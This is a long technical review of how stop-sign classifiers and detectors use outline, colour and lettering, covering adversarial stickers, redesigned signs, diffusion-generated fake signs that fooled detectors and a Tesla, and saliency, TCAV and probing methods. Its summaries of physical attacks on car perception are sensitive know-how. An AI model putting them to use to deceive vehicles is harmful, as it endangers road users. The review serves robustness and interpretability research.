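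Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks. The one car without memory recognised only stop signs, and none of the six patterns stopped it from detecting the sign.

### New colours on old outlines

Two studies from 2024 kept the outlines of road signs but changed what was on them, to make the signs harder to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) worked with three round prohibition signs and four triangular warning signs, all European-style. They replaced the black symbols with others that meant the same thing, such as a different drawing of a bicycle, and gave them new colours. A computer search picked the symbols and colours that best helped a network withstand attacks.

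All the networks had gone through adversarial training. The redesigned signs raised an 18-layer CNN's accuracy from 49% to 74% under invisible pixel changes, and from 68% to 84% under simulated stickers covering about 5% of the image. Its accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly. New colours helped more than new symbols. But colours picked at random did worse than new symbols in the usual colours, so colour helped only when it suited the network. People recognised the redesigned signs 90% to 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the originals.

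None of the seven was a stop sign, and their outlines are much less distinctive than an octagon. A classifier that used only the outline, round or triangular, would have to guess among three or four labels and would be right two times in seven. These networks had to use the symbol. The study is good evidence that they can also use the symbol's colour when it helps to separate the signs, but it can't show how much they relied on the outlines, because those never changed.

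Yang (2024), in *RED*, included stop signs. He kept the lettering and the outline of each American sign but replaced its plain background with a grid of coloured squares, different for each type of sign. He then trained networks to recognise the signs from a small visible piece of the picture:

| Share of the picture visible | Current signs | Signs with a 3 by 3 coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 96% |
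| 20% | 65% | 99% |
| 26% | 78% | 99% |
| 40% | 91% | 99% |

A piece that covers 13% of the picture can't show the whole outline of a sign that fills most of it. The networks barely needed more than such a piece when every type of sign had its own colours. They needed a larger piece for current signs, presumably because many types share a background colour, such as the yellow of warning signs. The figures are averages over 16 types, and stop signs may well be easier than most because few of the types are red.

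Yang's defence against stickers also works by pieces. The network classifies many small parts of the picture separately, and the most common answer wins. An ordinary network that saw whole pictures of current signs was right only 10% of the time under the sticker attack. With voting, accuracy on the same signs was 88%, and on the redesigned ones it was 99%. (The 88% needs some caution, because accuracy on clean signs with voting was only 82%, and an attack should not make a classifier better.)

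The jump from 10% to 88% came from changing the classifier while keeping today's signs, so the parts between the stickers must have contained enough information to identify most of the signs. The network that saw whole pictures failed because the stickers outweighed that information.

### Covered letters and added edges

A sticker on a stop sign hides whatever is beneath it, often part of the word, and adds a new shape with its own edges and colour. Either change could alter the classifier's label without affecting the octagon.

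A sticker's colour seems to matter as well as the area it covers. If hiding part of the sign were all that mattered, plain rectangles should work as well as a computed pattern, and larger ones should work better. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) tried plain black and white rectangles on pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, using the same kind of small network as Eykholt and colleagues. They usually found a position where the same rectangle changed all three labels, most often to "pedestrian crossing". As a black rectangle grew, the network's confidence in its wrong answers rose. With a white one, confidence rose and then fell, although black and white rectangles of the same size hide the same amount of the sign. This evidence is only a hint, because the test used one picture of each sign.

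Whether stickers cause an error also depends on where they are placed. Shua and colleagues first put their simulated stickers where Eykholt's team had put them on stop signs, but these rarely changed the label of other signs, so Shua's team had to search for new positions.

The sticker experiments therefore show that a complete octagonal outline isn't enough to guarantee a "stop" label, but they don't show that the classifiers ignore the outline. All the experiments changed the face of the sign and kept the octagon the same, so any support the octagon gave to "stop" was present whether the label was right or wrong. Testing whether the outline matters requires changing it while leaving the word uncovered, for instance by adding red patches that fill in the corners and turn the octagon into a square.

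## Is shape needed? Generated signs without the octagon, the red or the word

An easier way to change a stop sign's outline is to have an image generator draw a square one. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, did this with DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, and varied the sign's colour, word and surface pattern in the same way. All three generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until they have a picture that fits a written description, called a prompt.

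A detector that relies on the octagon should miss the square signs. If a detector still reports a stop sign when the octagon, the red and the word are all missing, it must be responding to something else.

### Square, blue, chequered and marked "hello"

The unchanged prompt was simply "stop sign". The researchers then asked for a square stop sign, a blue one, one with "hello" on it and one with a checkerboard painted on it, and finally for a sign with all four changes. They made 50 images for each prompt and ran five detectors on them, all trained on COCO. An image counted as detected if a detector found at least one stop sign anywhere in it with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The table gives the average for the five detectors:

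| What the prompt changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Word | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

For two of the three generators, changing the shape reduced detection more than any other single change, halving the rate for Stable Diffusion 2 and cutting it by a third for DeepFloyd. These detectors therefore seem to use the outline, although they still detected a stop sign in many of the images where the sign was supposed to be square.

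Changing the word made much less difference. A detector that relies on shape and colour would still identify a red octagon with "hello" on it as a stop sign, so we don't need hidden patterns to explain that result. Red octagons with other words are also rare in photographs of American roads, so training does little to make a detector depend on the word.

The checkerboard is harder to interpret because it adds something to the sign. The paint could cover both the red and the letters, which may be why it did so much damage to DALL-E 2's signs.

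Shape matters less for detecting stop signs than for detecting fire hydrants. In the same experiment, changing the shape reduced the average detection rate across the three generators from 89% to 63% for stop signs and from 88% to 26% for hydrants.

Results also differed widely between detectors. With all four cues changed, YOLOv5 found stop signs in none of the images from DALL-E 2 or DeepFloyd and in only 6% of those from Stable Diffusion 2. YOLOv3 found them in 60% of the DeepFloyd images. If the images contain a hidden pattern that means "stop sign", some detectors hardly respond to it.

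Sato and colleagues also trained four classifiers on objects cropped from COCO photographs. Depending on the generator, these labelled 47% to 78% of the images with everything changed as stop signs. But COCO has no other road-sign class, so "stop sign" may be the closest available label for a blue square sign. A detector's output is more informative because a detector can leave the sign unlabelled.

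### What people made of the same signs

The researchers showed some of the images to 82 people and asked whether each contained a stop sign. The table sets their answers for DeepFloyd's images beside the detectors' results:

| What the prompt changed | People who answered yes | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 98% |
| Shape | 19% | 66% |
| Colour | 11% | 88% |
| Word | 7% | 88% |
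| Pattern | 25% | 82% |
| All four | 8% | 32% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise the row for signs without the word, where detectors found 88% of the signs and 93% of the human answers were "no". But the two figures come from different sets of images. The researchers ran the detectors on all 50 images for each prompt and showed people only three, chosen from those that fooled at least one detector. The other 47 might have looked either more or less like stop signs to people.

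Only 65% of answers were "yes" even for real photographs of stop signs, which may be due to the wording of the question. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) reused the question and gives it as "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" Someone who recognised a square sign as an imitation stop sign could reasonably answer "no". For a red octagon reading "hello", "no" is arguably the correct answer, but a detector trained on COCO has no way to report an imitation.

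The human figures are therefore better evidence of which changes make a sign look wrong than of whether people recognise it. By that measure, the word mattered most. This part of the result has some support, because Ma and colleagues also found that people said "yes" least often when only the word was missing.

### Did the generators follow the prompts?

An image generator prompted for a blue stop sign might not produce one. Sato and colleagues say that the generators generally followed their prompts very closely, but they didn't have people check every image because of the cost.

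Ma and colleagues found that similar prompts often produced signs that still carried the word STOP. They separated the images with the word from those without it, pasted them onto photographs that contained no stop sign, and ran eight detectors on the results. The detectors found a stop sign in 45.8% of cases when the word was present and 15.3% when it was absent. Among human viewers, 68% saw a real stop sign when the word was present and 26% when it was absent.

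Some of the detections in the original experiment may therefore come from images that still contained a cue the generator was told to leave out. But the comparison doesn't show that the detectors relied on the word. The images with STOP on them may also have been redder or closer to an octagon, since a generator that didn't follow the instruction about the word may not have followed the others.

Detectors also differed on the images without the word. YOLOv4 found a stop sign in 1.6% of cases and Mask R-CNN in 44.4%.

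For a further test, Ma and colleagues generated images with their own method, DiffSign, which repeatedly adjusts the generator's inputs to raise YOLOv5's confidence that the image contains a stop sign. DiffSign also uses a second score to keep the image close to the unusual part of the prompt, such as a ghost painted on the sign. The researchers checked by hand that each image lacked the intended cue and still had the others.

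| Cue removed | Stop sign detected | People who saw a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Word | 82% | 19% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

The order of the cues for detectors resembles the original result for DeepFloyd, with shape mattering most among the single cues and the word least. The researchers used only three images for each prompt and give no figure for images with nothing removed. Because they designed the images to be detected, the 54% in the last row shows that it is possible to make pictures like these that detectors label as stop signs, but it doesn't measure how often a detector would mistake an ordinary blue square for one.

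### Hidden patterns or leftover cues?

Sato and colleagues suspect that the generators add non-robust features, the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. This is plausible, because a generator learns what goes with the words "stop sign" from a huge number of pictures and could reproduce patterns that people don't notice. The images with all four cues changed are the best evidence for it, because they contain no red octagon marked STOP for a detector to find.

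A blue square sign could still have other visible cues, such as a white border, a pole behind it and a road beside it. Sato and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would drop the word "stop" from the description and ask for a blue square road sign with "hello" and a checkerboard on it. If detectors called those images stop signs just as often, the words "stop sign" would not have added any hidden pattern that affected detection.

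When Ma and colleagues removed the part of their method that rewards detection, the detection rate for the stop-sign images fell to 0.9%, so including the words "stop sign" in a prompt is not always enough to make a detector respond. But the remaining score pulls the image towards the ghost, and may have removed the ordinary cues along with any hidden ones.

To test their explanation directly, Sato and colleagues borrowed Ilyas and colleagues' procedure for rebuilding training images so that they contain mainly robust features. They trained one ResNet-50 on rebuilt COCO crops, which they call the robustified classifier, and another on normal crops. If hidden patterns helped the normal classifier to label the altered signs, the robustified one should do worse on them:

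| Generator | Normal classifier, unchanged prompt | Normal classifier, all four changed | Robustified classifier, unchanged prompt | Robustified classifier, all four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 80% | 66% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Average | 93% | 78% | 93% | 61% |

("Accuracy" is an odd name for these figures, because the classifier scores a point for calling a blue chequered square a stop sign.)

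The robustified classifier fell further, from 93% to 61%, compared with 93% to 78% for the normal one. This is some evidence that fragile patterns contribute. But the robustified classifier still labelled most of the altered images "stop sign". If its training removed most of the fragile patterns, as intended, most of the effect must have another cause. Leftover visible cues and the lack of a better label are both possible causes.

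The results for individual generators fit the explanation poorly. Most of the difference between the two classifiers comes from DALL-E 2, whose altered images almost never fooled the detectors. For DeepFloyd, whose images fooled the detectors most often, the difference was only six percentage points.

On fire hydrants, the robustified classifier again lost more than the normal one. On horses, it scored only 26% even with unchanged prompts, so Sato and colleagues drew no conclusion from the horse test. The rebuilt horse images didn't look like horses to them.

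In the first of two further checks on the cause, they tested whether a generator and a classifier might share quirks because both had learned from the same photographs. They trained small generators and classifiers on separate halves of three simple datasets, and found that the classifiers did about as well on images from a generator trained on the other half. That makes shared photographs a less likely explanation, although these generators produced images of ordinary objects with no cues removed.

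The second check compared how accurately the generators rendered text. DeepFloyd did best, followed by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, and their average detection rates fell in the same order. The researchers suggest that a generator that can draw letters may also be able to draw patterns too subtle for people to see. A simpler explanation is that generators that are better at drawing letters are also better at drawing signs.

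Sato and colleagues say that their study can't determine the causes, and that the procedure for separating robust from non-robust features wasn't designed for generated images.

### Other scenes, angles and detectors

In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) studied what makes such images work by pasting each picture that Sato and colleagues had released into a street scene and onto a plain black background, at the same size and position. YOLOv5 generally found fewer "stop signs" in the street than on the black background. Position made little difference for large images, but the detector's confidence in small ones varied a good deal with position.

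Detection varied in ways a person wouldn't expect for a road sign. In one example, YOLOv5 labelled an image a stop sign with 80% confidence when it was placed in the sky, but missed the same image on the front of a building. Perhaps the plain sky made the image's outline easier to separate from the background.

Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, repeated the removal of cues with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and simulated views from every angle between the extreme left and the extreme right. Their figures are averages over those angles, so even images from the unchanged prompt score only about 60%. The table shows the average for five detectors and the two that differed most clearly over colour:

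| What the prompt changed | Average of five detectors | YOLOv5 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 57% | 75% |
| Shape | 31% | 28% | 45% |
| Colour | 45% | 21% | 72% |
| Word | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| Pattern | 38% | 30% | 48% |
| All four | 28% | 7% | 52% |

Changing the shape again did the most damage on average, and changing the word did the least. But changing the colour hurt YOLOv5 and the newer YOLOv10 more than changing the shape did. Removing the red hardly affected RT-DETR, which uses a transformer. These detectors saw the same images, so a failure by the image generator to follow the prompt can't explain why they differed, and they evidently rely on red to different degrees.

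RT-DETR also detected a stop sign in half of the views with everything changed, while YOLOv5 detected one in 7%. A hidden pattern could explain this difference if RT-DETR were much more sensitive to it. The difference could also arise if RT-DETR were more likely to label any road sign a stop sign, so a control without the words "stop sign" would be useful here too.

### Eleven prints in front of a Tesla

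Sato and colleagues printed 11 generated images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and held them up to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for eight of them.

That rate applies to a selected group, because Sato and colleagues had picked images that detectors, especially YOLOv5, recognised with high confidence. They report that two of the eight successful images came from the plain prompt "stop sign", so the generator hadn't been told to change any cue, though they say these two didn't look like stop signs. Without them, the car responded to six of nine images.

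According to their prompts, the six included a pink diamond, a spring-green diamond and a blue square with "hello" and a checkerboard. A red pentagon decorated for Halloween also worked, which is less surprising given its colour and straight sides. The three failures included another blue chequered square with "hello", from a different generator.

If the prints matched their prompts, the octagon was probably not necessary for this car. We can't tell what the car responded to instead, because the test included no comparison prints, such as a plain pink diamond that no generator had drawn. The effect was also less reliable at different distances, and the researchers doubt that it poses an immediate threat to fast-moving cars.

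Memory makes false signs easier to create than to prevent. Wang and colleagues point out that a false sign has to work only once on a car that stores the signs it detects. If the car detects it in stretch i of the approach with probability y_i, and the m stretches are again independent, then

p(detected at least once) = 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) … (1 − y_m)

If a car has a 20% chance of registering the false sign in each of five stretches of its approach, it will register the sign at least once 67% of the time. Stickers with the same 20% chance of hiding a real sign in each stretch would hide it for the whole approach only 0.03% of the time.

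A brief detection doesn't always make a car stop, however. Ma and colleagues placed Sato-style images in a driving simulator, both with and without the word STOP, and the simulated car stopped for neither in ten runs each. It did stop every time for their own DiffSign image, which the detector recognised from further away. (They also fooled two commercial cars, but with imitations of a speed limit sign and a children-crossing sign.)

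### A billboard, a burger logo and a T-shirt

Cars have also reacted to false stop signs that nobody designed to fool them. In April 2021 a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, found that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the cause was a billboard with a large picture of a stop sign, reminding drivers to stop for school buses.

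The car mistook a stop sign on a billboard for a real one because it missed the context. The octagon was correct, so a car that recognised signs entirely by shape would have made the same mistake. To avoid it, the car would have had to notice that the sign was part of an advertisement and that there was no junction for it to control. The case is weak evidence that the car didn't need a pole or a junction to detect a stop sign, but it doesn't show whether the car used the outline, the red or the word.

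Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) showed a stop sign for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road. A person might miss an image that brief, but it too was a picture of a stop sign.

A logo can share some of a stop sign's cues without the others. In 2020 a Tesla on Autopilot apparently mistook a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed down, according to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). The logo of the time was roughly round with red lettering, and had neither an octagonal outline nor the word STOP. If the report is accurate, a rough resemblance in shape and colour was enough to cause the mistake. But the story comes from Burger King's own advertising campaign, according to The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020).

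In a similar case a few months later, a Tesla mistook the red word "Coop" on a waving flag for a traffic light (Schrader, 2020, *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*). This is further evidence that red, rounded forms can mislead such a system, though the case did not involve a stop sign.

Waymo's driverless taxis have made the same mistake as Teslas. In 2024 they stopped for Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, when he stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. CarExpert reports that they drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that the cars were just stopping for a pedestrian, so he tried again from the footpath, apparently with the same result.

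Even the right response is debatable here. According to Carscoops, Carr suggested that the cars might have taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Drivers must obey signs that road workers hold up, so a car can't safely ignore a stop sign just because it is on a person instead of a pole.

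## Testing what a model attends to

The tests so far changed a picture and recorded the label that came out. Other methods estimate which pixels influenced the label, or examine the numbers inside the network. People often describe the result as what a model "attends to", but that phrase covers three different questions:

1. Where in the image is the evidence for the label?
2. Which property of that part of the image matters?
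3. If the network has computed that property, does the label depend on it?

An engineer who learns that the evidence is on the stop sign and not on the pole may still not know whether the classifier uses the red colour, the word "STOP" or the outline. Even if the engineer then finds that the network has computed an octagon, the label might not depend on it.

### Three ways to draw a saliency map

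A saliency map marks the pixels that seem to have influenced a model's output, usually in bright colours laid over the photograph. The simplest way to make one is occlusion:

1. A program runs the classifier on the photograph and notes the score for "stop sign", say 6.
2. It covers a small square of the photograph with grey and runs the classifier again. If the score falls to 4.5, it records 1.5 for that square.
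3. It moves the grey square and repeats the test until it has covered every part of the picture.

Occlusion works with any classifier, but it can miss evidence that has a substitute. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to its stop-sign score if it can read either half of the word STOP. Covering only "ST" or only "OP" leaves the score unchanged, so the occlusion map is blank over the word, although covering both halves would lower the score by 2 points.

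Shapley values deal with this by averaging each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be removed. The 2 points are lost only when both halves of the word are gone, so each half causes the loss in half of the orders and gets an average of 1. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) applies this method to connected shapes in a picture, removing them by covering them with grey. Twenty shapes have over a million combinations, so the program tests only a sample.

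A gradient map covers nothing. For every pixel value x, it shows how fast the label's score S would change if that value changed slightly:

map = ∂S/∂x

The program runs the picture through the network, then works backwards from the score through each layer to get the score's gradient for every pixel at once. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient map would be 3 at the first pixel and 0.5 at the second.

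*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to a 2014 paper and describes a known weakness, that gradients can saturate. Suppose redness adds to the score only up to a strength of 1. On a sign with a redness of 2, a slight change in redness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0 even though the red contributed a full point.

A variant called integrated gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black picture, and gradually turns it into the photograph. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In this example, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the method gives the correct contribution, 0.5 × 2 = 1.

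Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of a CNN instead of at the pixels. It combines the response maps of that layer's filters in four steps:

1. It calculates how much the label's score would change with each response in each map.
2. It averages these gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together.
4. It keeps the positive values and stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

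If two maps have responses of 5 and 2 at some position, and weights of 0.4 and −0.1, the value there is 5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8. The resulting map is coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last maps in ResNet-50 are only 7 by 7, so each value corresponds to a square 32 pixels across.

### A map lit up on the sign

The cues on a stop sign overlap, since the letters lie on the red and the red fills the octagon. Grad-CAM could therefore highlight the sign both for a classifier that uses only the red and for one that uses only the word.

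Even a finer saliency map may not show which feature a classifier uses. If a pixel map is bright along a stop sign's border, the classifier could be using the octagonal shape of the border or only the contrast between white and red paint. De Santis and colleagues give the similar example of a golf ball, where a saliency map can't show whether a network used the round shape or the dimples. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes the limitation as knowing where in an image a model responds without knowing what it responds to there.

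Prabhakaran and colleagues try to narrow the gap by naming each shape in their explanations, for instance as a large polygon or a small circle. The name describes the region that the program covered, not necessarily the property that affected the score. If the program paints grey over a red octagon that stands against the sky, the outline remains because the grey patch is also an octagon. The score falls mainly because the red and the lettering are gone, yet the explanation would attribute the fall to a polygon.

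Saliency maps are more informative about cues outside the sign. A map that is bright on the pole or the junction and dark on the sign would be good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on a shortcut, like the metal token on the chest X-rays.

### Would an untrained network give the same map?

A saliency map can help to explain a classifier only if it depends on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

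"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a saliency map, which is meant to show the pixels a network relies on, depends on what the network has learned. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and redraws the map each time. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so it has learned nothing general about what the objects look like. A map that stays the same in either test can't show what the original network learned.

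Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps look cleaner. Those maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that has no training.

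This failure matters for a stop sign because an edge detector would trace the octagon and the letters neatly. Someone looking at such a map could easily conclude that the classifier uses the outline, even though the map would look much the same for a network with random weights.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers. In one example, a bird remained visible in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. They explain that the method multiplies gradients by the picture itself, so the picture remains visible in the map.

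With a black baseline, that multiplication also causes a problem for red signs. Pure red has a value of 0 in the green and blue channels, so the product there is also 0, and the map can give no credit to the absence of green and blue. That absence is what distinguishes the red face from the white letters, which have high values in all three channels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises *Sanity Checks*, arguing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. In one experiment, each picture contained both a shape and a digit, and one network learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, along with the plain gradient, because its maps highlighted the object the network had learned to name.

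That defence of the method is fair for pictures with several objects, but a cropped picture of a stop sign is closer to the original tests because it contains only one object for a map to highlight. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to detectors, whose input pictures also include the sign's surroundings.

Passing the tests is also only a minimum requirement, since it shows that a map depends on the network's weights but not that it marks the right pixels.

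### Finding a shortcut without a hint

Engineers usually want these methods to reveal problems they don't already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the methods can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a spurious cue, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur, to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds.

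The researchers first confirmed that the networks relied on the planted cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to that class, which they called the spurious score. If pasting a pole into 100 such pictures of other signs made a classifier label 90 of them "stop sign", its spurious score for the pole would be 0.90. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

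When the researchers knew which cue to look for, saliency maps could confirm reliance on the tag and the stripes. The maps worked less well for the blur. They also wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a cue it did not use.

Spurious cues were harder to detect when they were unknown. The researchers compared maps from spurious and normal networks on images without the cue, and could not conclusively tell the networks apart with the methods they tested. This is unsurprising for saliency maps, which can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

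They also asked 200 people to judge from explanations whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. None of the methods helped people who had not been told about possible spurious cues. Only a concept test, of the kind described below, helped those who had been told, and only when the cues were visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanations and argues that some of them may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Fel found that saliency maps were enough for real users to identify biases in simple settings, but were of little use in complex ones.

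These results suggest that a map is a reasonable way to check a suspicion that a stop-sign classifier relies on the pole, provided the test photographs include poles. It is poorly suited to discovering a camera artefact that nobody has thought of.

### A direction for "octagon"

Concept tests address the question of which property matters. The best known is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on the fact that each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of numbers is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as "octagon" may correspond to a direction in that space. The test has five steps:

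1. A researcher collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations in one layer.
3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction v at right angles to its dividing line, pointing towards the concept pictures, stands for the concept.
4. For each photograph of a stop sign, the researcher calculates the gradient g of the "stop sign" score with respect to the activations. If g · v is positive, a small step in the direction of the concept would raise the score.
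5. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs for which this is true:

TCAV score = (number of images with g · v > 0) / (number of images)

If a step towards "octagon" would raise the score in 45 of 50 photographs of stop signs, the TCAV score is 90%.

The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so a step that raises the label's score by 0.01 counts as much as one that raises it by 3. De Santis and colleagues point out that "grass" and "dimples" could therefore get the same TCAV score for a golf ball, even if the dimples contributed far more. Their method combines a concept's direction with integrated gradients to estimate the concept's contribution in a single picture, and it also maps where the network recognises the concept. In a controlled experiment with a known answer, their method came closer to that answer than TCAV did.

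The example pictures cause a more serious problem for stop signs. A simple case is a layer with only two activations, one that is 1 for an octagon and one that is 1 for red. If the classifier's score is just three times the red activation, g is (0, 3) for every picture.

Suppose the researcher uses octagons in many colours as examples, and random pictures with the same mix of colours for comparison. The two sets differ only in the first activation, so v is (1, 0). Then g · v is 0 and the TCAV score for "octagon" is 0%, which is correct.

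If the researcher instead uses photographs of real stop signs as the octagon examples and compares them with random pictures that have neither cue, the two sets differ in both activations. Then v is (1, 1), g · v is 3 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 100%. Because every octagon in the examples was also red, the score would indicate that the octagon matters to a classifier that doesn't use it.

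### Blue diamonds reading STOP

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of traffic-sign pictures that removes this correlation. It has 7,227 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each combining one shape, one colour scheme and one symbol on a random background. The five shapes are triangle, inverted triangle, circle, octagon and diamond. The colour schemes include red, blue and yellow, and the symbols include the word STOP and various speed limits. Many combinations don't exist on any road, such as a blue diamond reading STOP or a yellow triangle with a limit of 100 km/h.

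The stop sign is the only real German sign that is octagonal and the only one that reads STOP, so a test for "octagon" that responded to the word instead would make no mistakes on real signs. In the new images, all the shapes are equally common. If each shape also appears equally often with the word STOP, only about one STOP image in five shows an octagon, and a test that relied on the word would be wrong about the other four.

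Dankworth and colleagues used the images to train probes, which are small linear classifiers that each predict one property from a layer of a network whose weights stay fixed. They mixed in some ordinary signs so that the probes would work on real photographs, but this brought back a little of the old correlation.

They then examined five networks trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and a second version of each trained with a shortcut available. To create the shortcut, they pasted a 5-by-5-pixel square in the same place at the left of every training image, with a different colour for each type of sign. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last three columns show how well the probes could detect each cue in the networks trained with the shortcut.

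| Network | Ordinary signs, normal training | Ordinary signs, shortcut training | Octagon probe | Red probe | STOP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a small CNN | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| M3, a CNN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-8, a CNN | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| VGG-16, a CNN | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

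Training with the rectangle made four of the five networks much worse on ordinary signs, and the vision transformer failed almost completely. M3 was unaffected, so networks do not always learn to rely on a shortcut that is available in every training image.

The probes could nevertheless read the octagon and the red almost perfectly from all five networks. This suggests that most of these networks had encoded both cues but made little use of them in choosing a label. Dankworth and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and there are reasons for caution. The scores for ordinary signs cover all types of sign, and the networks may have scored better than average on stop signs. Red is also so easy to read from pixels that a probe might find it in an untrained network.

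In the vision transformer, information about the word STOP was easier to read after training with the shortcut than after normal training, even though the network had become much worse at recognising signs. The STOP probe's score rose from 0.20 to 0.50, while the network's own score on ordinary signs fell from 0.92 to 0.13. The probe scores for symbols are less reliable than those for shapes, however, because the dataset guarantees only 15 images of each symbol.

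The researchers mainly wanted to remove shortcuts. They wrote rules such as "a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, red and reads STOP". They altered images until a network's label and its probes broke these rules, then retrained the network on the altered images and clean ones. This raised the vision transformer's score on ordinary signs from 0.132 to 0.939. They conclude that attacking the rules removes shortcuts better than an ordinary adversarial attack.

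The advantage is small. Retraining with an ordinary attack raised the same network to 0.926, and retraining with images altered to *obey* the rules raised it to 0.925. For two of the five networks, the rule-breaking images did no better than the ordinary attack. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from retraining on altered images of any kind.

Dankworth and colleagues also warn against treating agreement with the rules as evidence of how a network decides. A rule of the form "if octagonal and red, then stop sign" holds automatically whenever the probes find no octagon. The vision transformer trained with the shortcut could hardly recognise a sign, yet it satisfied 87% of the rules on ordinary signs, compared with 83% for the normally trained one.

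### An outline the label doesn't follow

The same gap between what a network encodes and what it uses appears in research on shape and texture. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked for shape inside ResNet-50 in two ways. They first repainted each photograph in several textures to count the activations that carry information about shape and texture. An activation carries information about shape if it stays similar when only the texture changes, and about texture if it stays similar for different objects with the same texture.

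One statistical method estimates that 349 of the 2,048 activations in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50 respond to shape and 692 to texture. In a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, the estimates are 536 for shape and 477 for texture. "Shape" here can't mean only the whole outline, because the method also attributes 276 activations to shape in a BagNet that sees patches only 9 pixels wide.

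The researchers then tried to recover each object's silhouette. They fixed the network's weights and trained a small read-out module on its last layer to mark the pixels that belonged to an object. A second module also had to give each pixel the right category. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true silhouettes, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%.

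| ResNet-50 | Silhouette | Silhouette with category |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained for each of these tasks | 82.2% | 68.1% |

A network trained only to label photographs encoded silhouettes nearly as well as one trained specifically to find them. Yet networks with the same architecture usually choose the label that matches the texture when shape and texture conflict. We therefore can't predict which label a network will choose just from knowing that it encodes shape.

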